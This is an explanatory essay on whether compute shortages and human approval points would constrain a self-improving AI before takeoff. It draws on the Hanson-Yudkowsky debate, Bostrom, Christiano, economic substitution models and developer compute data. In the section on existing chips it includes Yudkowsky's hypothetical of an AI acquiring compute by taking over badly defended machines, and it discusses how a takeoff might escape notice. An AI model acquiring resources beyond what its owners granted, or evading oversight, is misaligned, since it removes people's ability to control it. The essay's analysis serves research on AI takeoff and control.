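# Would compute and human decisions constrain a self-improving AI before takeoff?

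## What is a self-improving AI, and what does it need from people?

A self-improving AI is an AI system that does the work of making AI systems better, either by changing itself or by building a successor. Computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the 1960s because a better system is also a better designer, so one improvement could make the next come sooner. Every such system runs on chips, and at present people own the chips and decide what runs on them. This raises two separate questions. One is whether a shortage of computing power, or compute (measured in operations or chip-hours), would limit the system's growth. The other is whether people would have a real choice to continue or stop before that growth became too fast for them to keep up with.

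### Seed AI, recursive self-improvement and takeoff

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine to be very expensive, and suspected that it might be hard to raise the money without building the machine first.

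In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described a seed AI as an AI built to understand and improve its own design, starting from modest ability. He thought that programmers would dominate the early stages, giving the system small parts of itself to work on and simple measures of success, and that an impressive result might bring in funding for far more hardware. Later accounts tend to leave out this reliance on people. For example, LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Seed AI* describes a program that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention".

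In recursive self-improvement, each AI system builds a better successor, which then does the same. Some authors use the term more loosely. For example, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even where humans still do almost all of the work. Recursive self-improvement in the narrower sense has not happened yet, according to *When AI builds itself* (2026) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, though AI systems already do a growing share of the company's research.

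Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years. The Alignment Forum's *Recursive self-improvement* gives the older terms for these, hard and soft takeoff. Researchers disagree about whether a takeoff will happen at all. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) acknowledges that many researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion.

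Today's leading models are neural networks, whose abilities depend on billions of numbers that a training process sets and very little on code that a programmer could rewrite. The Alignment Forum entry lists neural networks among the designs that would have a harder time improving themselves. They have to take a longer route, finding a better method or better data and then training a successor. Training takes a great many chips, which somebody has to provide. Compute therefore matters more than it seemed to when people pictured a program editing its own source code, which takes little compute.

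### From an idea to a released model

An AI developer uses its chips for three purposes. Training compute goes into the run that produces a model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs that test ideas and produce no released model. Inference compute runs a finished model, whether to serve customers or to do research as an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself). Much of the hardware can serve any of the three purposes, so a developer can move chips between them without buying more. The way a developer divides its chips among them is called its compute allocation.

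Outsiders know little about who approves what at AI developers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that governments consider requiring developers to report how they split spending among staff, experiments and research agents, and how they decide to widen the internal use of a model. The following account of who grants compute therefore describes how large companies commonly work, and individual developers will differ.

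Developing a model begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a new source of data, or a more efficient way to train. People can come up with these without using compute. AI agents need inference compute to do so, but a team would normally draw it from a standing allowance without asking for new approval. Ideas may no longer be scarce. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with highly capable models, have produced far more ideas than the company can pursue.

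Researchers next test a change by training small models with and without it, comparing the results, and extrapolating to full size. Research managers divide the compute for these experiments among projects, and a single project's share can be small. In one Anthropic project from April 2026, agents spent 800 cumulative hours on an open problem in AI safety and used roughly $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment after people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Together, though, experiments can use more of a developer's chips than anything else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

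The ideas that survive go into a large training run. Chan and colleagues note that such a run can take three months or more, and it ties up a large block of chips for the whole time. Senior management has to approve the run. Its decision depends on earlier decisions by investors who put up the money, cloud companies that rent out data centres, and chip makers who decide which orders to fill.

The large run produces a model with broad knowledge but poor behavior, and further training makes it useful. Staff show it examples of good work, or give it tasks such as mathematics and coding problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. The compute counts as training compute, though much of it goes into running the model to produce the attempts. Management approves this compute more easily than a new large run because it comes in smaller amounts. Chan and colleagues mention repeated further training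 of one model as a possible way for self-improvement to avoid the months that a new run takes. A developer might then get several rounds of improvement from a single approval for a large run.

Safety and evaluation teams test what the model can do and what harm it might cause. This testing uses inference compute, but little compared with the training run, and the teams seldom have to compete for chips. Whoever decides the next step may or may not act on their findings.

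The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model for its own work, whether or not it releases the model publicly. Agents running on the new model can help design the next one, which closes the self-improvement loop. These agents consume inference compute, and executives decide how much to allocate to them. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at AI research, with running costs like today's, a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. They add that substantial automation could happen without anyone outside the company being able to see it.

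Release is the last step, and self-improvement does not require it. Executives decide whether to release a model, and once they do, customers use inference compute. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think-tank at Georgetown University, expects this to slow research. In the Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026), she points out that companies must divide data-centre capacity among paying customers, training and open-ended research, so heavy customer demand leaves less for research in the short term. In the longer term, those customers also pay for more chips.

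People supply both labour and permission along this route. The labour includes writing code, judging results and, according to the Hindustan Times article, negotiating for data that nobody has digitised yet. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. More capable AI could remove the need for all of this labour, but greater capability alone would not remove the need for permission, because even an agent that is excellent at research runs on chips that belong to someone else.

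### Doing more with the same chips

Developers can get more out of compute by improving their algorithms, as well as by buying or reassigning chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so it rises as methods improve. If the compute needed for some ability falls to a third in a year, a training run that used to fill a cluster for ninety days takes thirty, or the developer can train three such models in the original ninety.

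Ord writes the corresponding relation for research labour as L = CA, where L is the amount of AI labour, C is the compute devoted to it and A is the efficiency with which the AI runs. If C stays fixed and A triples, L triples too: chips that supported the equivalent of 10,000 researchers now support 30,000. (Savings in training and savings in running need not go together. A model that is cheaper to train is not automatically cheaper to run.)

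One small case shows the size of such gains and why they are hard to measure. OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 168 hours to train on 32 chips, according to the Hindustan Times article. In 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of about the same ability in three hours on eight chips. Chip-hours fell from 5,376 to 24, but the later chips were also faster, so the drop overstates the gain from better methods. Karpathy then cut the time to just over two hours himself and gave the task to an AI agent, which brought it down to one hour and 39 minutes within a week. The agent's gain is easier to measure because it changed only software, such as the starting values for the run. Its changes cut the training time by 18%, so the same machine could do about 1.2 times as much in the same time.

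This was a tiny model with an easily measured goal, close to the early stage that Yudkowsky described, in which the programmer supplies the measure of success and the AI improves a part. We can infer little from it about how fast a leading model could improve itself. But the work went faster without anyone having to approve another chip, which shows why controlling chip purchases does not fully control growth.

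### What counts as a human decision

A human decision point is a moment when identifiable people can refuse the next step and their refusal would stop or delay it. A formal approval that nobody would withhold does not count.

The requirement of identifiable people excludes steps that result from thousands of small acts with nobody responsible for the sum. The requirement that refusal have an effect excludes turning down a request for new chips if agents can make the next advance on the chips they already have. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck, so reviewers certainly cause a delay when they reject a change. But they delay only one change among a great many, and the rejection is a decision about takeoff only if the next step depends on that piece of code.

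Formal approvals are the hardest to judge, because the test depends on what people would have done. For example, AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, proposed a new way to spread work across Google's data centres which, according to the Hindustan Times article, saved 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. Whoever approved the change had no reason to refuse, because it freed computing power with no downside. If the freed chips had gone to research agents, the approval would have increased AI's research capacity without anyone considering whether to do so.

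A person who approves a step has made a decision only if some finding would have led them to refuse. An executive who would have gone ahead whatever the tests showed, because a competitor is a month behind, has not made one, even though they have the same authority and sign the same approval as an executive who weighed a worrying result and went ahead, perhaps wrongly. The difference is easier to see when conditions are set in advance. Anthropic argues that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and an approval process with none of these gives an outsider little reason to think that refusal was ever possible.

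A company can have a decision point over its own next model while the field as a whole has none. Anthropic says that a single developer could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which developer is ahead. The claim that people "could have stopped it" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which people and what they could have stopped.

### Two questions and four answers

With these definitions, the two opening questions are separate, and the answer to one doesn't settle the other. One is whether limited compute would hold back a self-improving AI. The other is whether people would reach a human decision point before takeoff put the AI beyond their control.

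| | People face a real choice | People face no real choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute limits growth** | Each generation needs a new run on a larger cluster, and a board that has read the test results might refuse to fund it. | Growth keeps pace with the building of data centres, but companies ordered these years ago to serve customers and nobody would cancel them. |
| **Compute does not limit growth** | Better methods suffice on existing chips, but the process starts only when executives hand research over to agents, and they might decline. | Better methods suffice, and agents take over research through a long series of small tasks that nobody thinks of refusing. |

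A self-improving AI could be limited by compute without being limited by human decisions, even though large purchases usually need someone's approval. This is the case in the top right of the table. New models still take more compute to train than their predecessors, which, as the Hindustan Times article argues, ties progress to the pace of data-centre construction. That would slow a takeoff and give people time, but the time would be of little use if buyers would make every purchase anyway. Anthropic's description of full recursive self-improvement comes close to this case. In it, the pace depends entirely on the availability of compute or the speed at which AI systems find efficiencies, while people move mostly into oversight. The description leaves open whether that oversight would include a power to refuse that anyone might actually use.

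A takeoff that needs no new chips could still need human consent to start. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can use improved software in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A process that runs on software alone could therefore leave people few pauses in which to reconsider. But someone would still first have to allocate chips to research agents and give them enough freedom to act on their own results. If executives know what that allocation may lead to and could refuse it, people have a real choice, though quite possibly only one.

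## Why did some expect a takeoff that no one authorises, and others one that must be paid for?

Early writers on takeoff disagreed about how much a self-improving AI would need from outside. Yudkowsky expected it to find most of its improvements in its own code, so there would be little left for anyone to approve once the first such machine was running. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected any such system to depend on suppliers, customers and other developers. They debated this in blog posts in late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both positions have implications for who grants compute, though that was not their main subject.

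### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky started by observing that every earlier process of improvement relied on a fixed mechanism. Evolution produced increasingly complex animals, but apart from rare changes such as sex, the animals did not alter how evolution works. People invented science and computers with much the same brain that invented farming. A seed AI would be different because the part that makes the improvements is also code, which the AI can improve.

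Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a post from the debate, compared self-improvement with investing. If an owner spends the interest on a bond each year, the total, counting the interest spent, grows in a straight line, y = mt, where m is the return and t is time. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on the amount already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially. At a return of 10%, 100 becomes 200 after ten years in the first case and about 272 in the second. An AI might do better, because a smarter system could also raise m. Yudkowsky thought this loop would either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", his term for an extremely rapid gain in ability. A pace that people could comfortably follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect them.

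A reader objected beneath the post that the equation contains no such gap, since m can take any value and a small m gives slow growth. The reader was right about the equation, but Yudkowsky's claim also assumes that the speeds people would find manageable are a small part of the speeds a computer might reach. He made that assumption elsewhere in the debate, where he calculated that a processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and considered the whole range a narrow window. It's hard to draw a conclusion from this calculation, because nobody knows how many steps an improvement takes. Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, and he said that a takeoff lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week.

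### Chips that already exist

Yudkowsky also thought that much of the necessary hardware already existed, but that nobody yet knew how to use it for thinking. In 2008 a processor ran at about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. He suspected that the brain makes up for its slowness by doing a great many things at once, and that a well-designed program on a midsize cluster could think much faster than a person.

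A hardware overhang is a stock of existing chips that a new method could exploit at once. The larger the overhang, the less a shortage of compute would slow the first stages of growth, and the fewer purchases there would be that someone could refuse.

He did accept that compute sets a limit. Summarising his position near the end of the debate, he said that self-improvement would carry the AI close to the limits of its current hardware. But he expected those limits to be very high compared with a human brain. If he was right, compute would run short only after takeoff, too late to help prevent it.

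One of Yudkowsky's examples begins with a shortage of compute. An AI running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then gets far more computing power, by renting it or by taking over badly defended machines. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times as much compute might make the AI only ten times faster, which would still cut the fifty years to five. Limited compute therefore holds this system back for a while, but it can get more from sources other than its owners.

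### Returns on reinvested thought

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) put the disagreement in terms closer to economics in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He proposed that the quantity that matters is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much additional thinking ability a system gains by using its present ability to obtain better algorithms and faster or additional processors.

He explained it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions, and k is the average number of new neutrons for each old one. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its activity doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

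The doubling took as long as two minutes only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the breakdown of fission products. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The example helps separate compute from human choice, though Yudkowsky said that he intended no argument by analogy, and uranium is a poor guide to AI. The value of k determines whether growth continues, and the delay between rounds determines whether anyone has time to interrupt it. Suppose each round of self-improvement makes a system 10% better. Ten rounds make it about 2.6 times as good, which takes ten days if each round takes a day, or two and a half years if each needs a three-month training run.

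Yudkowsky described three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and even millions of brilliant machines achieve only a little more than one would. In "intelligence combustion", which he attributed roughly to Hanson, k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, because a system can rewrite its software or get more servers "without the need to build new chip factories first".

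His main evidence for the explosion was human evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and evolution produced it without needing exponentially more time for each gain in ability. This is some evidence against the fizzle, at least up to human level. It is much weaker evidence about how long a round would take for a machine, or what it would cost.

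### Bostrom's relation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a simpler formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further gain requires.

Suppose a system scores 100 points on some scale of ability. Its human staff supply 20 units of effort a year, and each additional point takes 2 units, so the system gains 10 points a year. The system then starts to supply effort too, in units equal to 40% of its score each year. Total effort rises from 20 to 60 units a year, and progress rises to 30 points a year. When the score reaches 200, the system supplies 80 units a year and the staff still supply 20. If a point still takes 2 units, progress is now 50 points a year. But if the easy improvements have run out and each point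 takes 10 units, progress falls back to 10 points a year, even though the system is twice as capable and does four-fifths of the work.

Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff in effect assumes that further gains in intelligence won't become harder fast enough to prevent one. Bostrom suggested that a system might be easy to improve just when it reaches human level. One reason he gave was a "hardware overhang", meaning that more computing power would already be available than the system needs to run.

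The formula has no separate term for compute or permission. A shortage of chips could lower optimisation power, because fewer copies of the system can work at once, or raise recalcitrance, because ideas have to wait for experiments. The effect of withdrawing permission depends on how the staff do it. If the staff in the example only stopped work when the score reached 200, effort would fall by a fifth, but if they also switched off the chips, the system's own effort would end too.

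### Hanson's suppliers

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which spends millions on a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge able to dominate most industries. He thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. He understood better than almost anyone what computers would be good for, but his team did not become radically productive. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

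Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. Yudkowsky replied that a mind is different because its output feeds back quickly into its own design, and that Engelbart's group lacked this fast feedback. That difference makes the case weak evidence about AI, since Engelbart's tools helped people think but could not think for them.

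Hanson objected that the mathematics of takeoff leaves too much out. In a real economy, dozens of factors grow together, each speeding up some of the others, and the result is usually steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two factors that speed each other up can easily show runaway growth because it ignores the rest. Hanson also considered a project that makes a series of deep discoveries, each of which doubles its effectiveness. Twenty such discoveries would make the project about a million times more effective, but he thought even that was nowhere near enough to take over the world. He had also seen little in AI research to suggest that such discoveries come in long runs.

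Hanson thought historical trends pointed to a transition lasting several years, after which the world economy might grow a hundred or a thousand times faster than it did before. But he doubted that one project could achieve this alone. If AI developers share standards, buy from one another and copy each other's advances, the whole sector might grow very quickly without any single system getting far ahead of the rest.

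Even if growth has to be paid for, there may be no identifiable person who could stop it. Yudkowsky answered that AI systems might collectively pull ahead of humans even if none pulled ahead of the others. In an economy like Hanson's, any chip seller or data centre investor could refuse a particular deal, but another might take it, and nobody decides how much the economy grows in total.

Hanson suggested that people might slow a takeoff by requiring developers to show that they could pay for plausible harm, perhaps through insurance. Worried insurers would then test for dangers and delay development where necessary. This would give insurers a real decision to make if they could refuse cover and developers could not go ahead without it.

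Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much a slower takeoff would help people stop the AI. Hanson said that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". The blog post *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes that self-improvement might be hard to detect early because it may need few outside inputs. By the same reasoning, a system that has to order chips and electricity on a large scale is harder to hide, so a compute limit could help people notice a takeoff as well as slow it.

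### Christiano's weaker predecessors

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to invent than the thing itself. Since many people are trying to build powerful AI, somebody should build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anybody builds one that is excellent at it. The mediocre version would already speed up research, so the excellent one would arrive in a world that was changing fast and had some experience with such systems.

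He gave a test for this in *Arguments about fast takeoff*. A takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far beyond anything the world economy has managed, so "slow" here is still extraordinary. (The definition measures economic output. In principle AI's ability at research could race ahead while the economy took longer to show it.)

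Yudkowsky's best counterexample is again the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees are closely related and have similar brain anatomy, but only humans build computers, which suggests that a few last changes can make an enormous difference. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, whereas AI developers look for whatever is useful at every stage, so they are less likely to miss a large gain that is only a few changes away. That seems a fair reply, although it depends on developers knowing where to look. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about their later debate, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

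Christiano's picture appeals to those who want room for human choice because the weaker systems serve as a warning. People could test near-human AI before superhuman AI existed, and governments would have time to get involved. But gradual progress can still be too quick for that. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, from the same blog, describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Planning and building a large data centre also takes about three years, and many laws take longer.

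### The argument from resource allocation

Hanson's suppliers and Christiano's weaker predecessors can be combined into an argument that people would keep control:

1. Each generation of AI needs more chips, power and time than the last.
2. People own the chips and the power supply.
3. An AI project gets more of them only when somebody decides to grant more.
4. Evidence about the last generation is available before that decision.
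5. So people can intervene before takeoff.

The argument starts with a claim about compute and ends with one about choice, and most of the trouble lies in between.

An AI can make training more efficient without anyone granting it more chips. The agent that sped up the training of Karpathy's small model, for example, used the chips it already had. Economists use growth models to try to estimate whether such gains could continue with a fixed stock of chips.

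The chips that people have already granted may also be enough for a takeoff. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's chips could run millions of expert researchers without any new purchase. Someone would still have decided to buy those chips, but it might have been an investment committee that approved them two years earlier to serve customers, with no thought of takeoff.

Under this argument, every approval also counts as a chance to intervene, even one that nobody would have withheld. A test may miss the ability that matters, its results may arrive after the next run has started, or people may see the results and ignore them. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano about Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky cited the Covid pandemic as a reason to expect little from governments in response to warnings. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective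 Altruism Forum, suggests that people who see AI become more capable than they are in many fields might grow more careful, or might start leaving decisions to the AI. The author could not tell which, and it is hard to see how anyone could know in advance.

The argument is strongest when each generation needs a large new purchase, the buyer has seen bad results from the last one, and no rival is waiting to buy the chips. Some future decisions could meet these conditions, but the argument gives no reason to think that all of them will.

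### What deep learning changed

The seed AI imagined in 2008 was a program whose important parts a programmer could read. In deep learning, the training of large neural networks, most of a system's ability lies in its weights, the numbers that training sets, and nobody knows in detail what each one does. A model with full access to its own weights would face roughly the same problem as a person with a complete map of their own neurons.

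In 2008, a reader commenting on *Hard Takeoff* objected that an AI's code would probably be small and already well optimised, while its mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients that it might be unable to reorganise. The AI could still build a better successor, but it might not be able to improve itself. This turned out to be a good description of what developers do now.

The code that trains a model is still ordinary code, and an AI can rewrite it. But so far, finding out whether a change helped has required new experiments and training runs. These add a delay that the self-editing program didn't have, and the people who allocate chips can refuse to approve them.

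Deep learning seems to favour Hanson in another respect. He expected AI to improve mostly by accumulating content, with architecture (the basic design) playing a minor part. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and that architecture depended mostly on deep insights. The systems that worked needed enormous amounts of data and computing power, which is closer to Hanson's view, although a few general designs also mattered a great deal.

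But the case for a fast takeoff never depended entirely on a program editing itself. Yudkowsky expected the big jump to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. Such an AI wouldn't need access to its own weights, because it could invent a better training method and use it to train a successor. The remaining question would be how many expensive experiments it needed to invent that method.

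In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, thinks that losses along the way will prevent a fast takeoff. He says recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, improvements that grow from one model to the next, and no friction that wears the process down. He grants that AI agents are already useful for narrow goals such as lowering a model's error on a test. But building a leading model means making many methods work together, and he judges that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He expects more agents and compute to bring more repetition and waste, and progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. These are the judgements of someone who knows the work, but he doesn't measure the losses. They also describe the AI of early 2026, and a model that was better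 at combining methods would remove part of the friction.

Models can also improve quickly without being retrained from scratch. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, developers take a model they have already trained and train it further on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and coding problems. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026), a critic of the idea, credits this method with much of the improvement in coding and mathematics that users noticed from early 2025. He points out that progress on problems with checkable answers need not carry over to the other skills a system would need to improve itself. That is a good reason not to extrapolate too far. Still, writing code is a large part of AI research.

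Better data can help in the same way, and so can better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes, check its work or divide a task among several copies. Improving scaffolding doesn't require changing the weights. An AI agent can write new scaffolding, test versions on a set of tasks and keep the best one, using inference compute that its team already has. How much ability developers can get out of an existing model this way is unclear, and at some point they may have to train a new one. Until then, an engineer could deploy a better scaffold in an afternoon, and the executives who approve training runs might never hear about it.

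## Can more AI researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems became expert researchers, a leading developer could run millions of them. But researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a change to a neural network will help, so they have to test it, which takes chips. According to the compute bottleneck objection, a shortage of chips for testing would keep research from speeding up much, however many researchers there were. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed, would then be unlikely.

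Suppose a developer has enough compute for 100 tests a week. If it employs 1,000 people, each can run a test every ten weeks. If it replaces them with a million AI researchers, each can run a test every 10,000 weeks, or about once every 190 years. The developer still gets 100 results a week, and may get fewer because the AI researchers run on chips that could have run tests.

A million researchers would presumably choose the 100 tests more carefully, and might find ways to run each on fewer chips. The disagreement is about how much that would help.

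### How developers divide their research compute

Developers already spend most of their research compute on experiments, broadly defined. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with roughly 10% going to the final training runs for its released models. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the other 90% includes generating artificial training data and training models that the company never released. The share for tests of new ideas is therefore smaller than 90%, by an unknown amount.

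The estimate is also rough in other ways. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figure for the last quarter is a forecast. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final run from the likely number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price, allowing for 40,000 to 100,000 chips over 90 to 165 days. For the other models, it estimated how many operations the training took and converted these into a cost. But even if the final runs cost twice as much as the central estimate, they would still be a fifth of the total.

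Two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, published their spending before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, so OpenAI was not the only developer to spend most of its research compute budget on other work. These are shares of money, and chips do less work per dollar in experiments than in a final run because they sit idle between tests or while someone fixes a failed job. AI systems working as engineers around the clock could presumably recover some of that idle time.

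The division may have changed since. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders can't tell how much compute this left for experiments without knowing the starting share.

The large share of compute that goes to experiments is some evidence for the objection, since developers probably wouldn't use so much on them if good ideas were enough. It also means that a developer that already knew what to build could make its final runs several times larger without buying more compute. Somebody would have to approve the change, but that could be a research manager working within an existing budget, who might see it as routine.

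The stock of chips is also not fixed in practice. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research compute at a projected $9 billion for 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. It also reports that OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute of all kinds for 2026. A shortage could therefore slow research for a while and then ease, if investors kept paying.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). The usual formula for research with two inputs is:

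F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the amount of useful research done in a given time, K is experimental compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute counts relative to labour. ρ (rho) is a convenient way of writing σ. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so F = K^γ × L^(1−γ) replaces it. At σ = 0, F is the smaller of K and L.

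With equal weights (γ = 0.5) and today's compute and labour each counted as 1, research output F is also 1. If labour grows 1,000-fold while compute stays at 1, F rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266, when σ is 2 (ρ = 0.5). When σ is 0.5 (ρ = −1), F rises only to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), which is just under 2. No amount of labour could raise it above 2 in that case, because extra labour only shrinks the 0.5/1,000 term, which is already close to zero.

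| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Below 1 they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on output. Many arguments about takeoff depend on whether the elasticity is above or below 1, but for any realistic number of researchers, output changes gradually as the elasticity crosses 1. With 1,000 times the labour, output rises 32-fold at an elasticity of 1 and tenfold at 0.83, and tenfold faster research would still be a drastic change. If compute had a weight of two thirds, output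 at an elasticity of 1 would rise tenfold instead of 32-fold.

(F measures research effort. How far a given effort moves AI forward also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.)

The elasticity also affects how much people can control research by deciding who gets chips. Suppose a developer has 1,000 times today's labour, and its worried managers cut experimental compute by 90%. At an elasticity of 0.5, research output falls by 90%, but at 2 it falls by only about 4%. To slow research much in that case, the managers would have to cut the inference compute that runs the AI researchers. Running a tenth as many AI researchers would lower output by about 89% at an elasticity of 2, but by only about 1% at 0.5.

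### Evidence from four developers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of this elasticity for AI developers. They used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. They assumed that a developer buys whichever mix of labour and compute gets its research done most cheaply. If so, the mix responds to prices as follows:

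ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If a developer responds by using twice as much compute per employee, its elasticity is 1. If it uses more than twice as much, it is replacing labour with compute readily, and its elasticity is above 1.

Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even faster. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about sixfold. An elasticity that high would make compute a weak constraint on AI researchers.

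They then considered that leading models had grown enormously over the same years. A test on a model of 2016 size may reveal little about how to build one of 2024 size, so researchers may need larger tests as models grow. In an alternative version of the model, they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close enough to the size of the leading models to be informative:

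E = xK/T

T is training compute, and x accounts for researchers' ability to learn from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the difference between the estimate and 0 is well within the margin of error. An elasticity of 0 would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

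A simplified example shows how the same spending can produce such different answers. Suppose a developer starts with ten researchers, each paid $100. A unit of compute costs $1 and a useful experiment takes 100 units. The developer buys 1,000 units, enough for ten experiments. Some years later it has 20 researchers, still paid $100 each. Compute now costs $0.10 a unit, but models have grown, so a useful experiment takes 10,000 units. The developer buys 200,000 units, enough for 20 experiments.

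If compute is measured in units, its price fell tenfold and the developer went from 100 units per researcher to 10,000, a hundredfold rise, which gives an elasticity of 2. If it is measured in experiments, the price rose tenfold, from $100 to $1,000, and the developer still bought one per researcher, which gives an elasticity of 0. The developer's behaviour is the same in both calculations, so the elasticity depends entirely on whether research needs compute or needs large experiments.

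Whitfill and Wu could not say which version is right. They had better data for the version with raw compute. But if that version were correct, allowing for model size should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it enormously.

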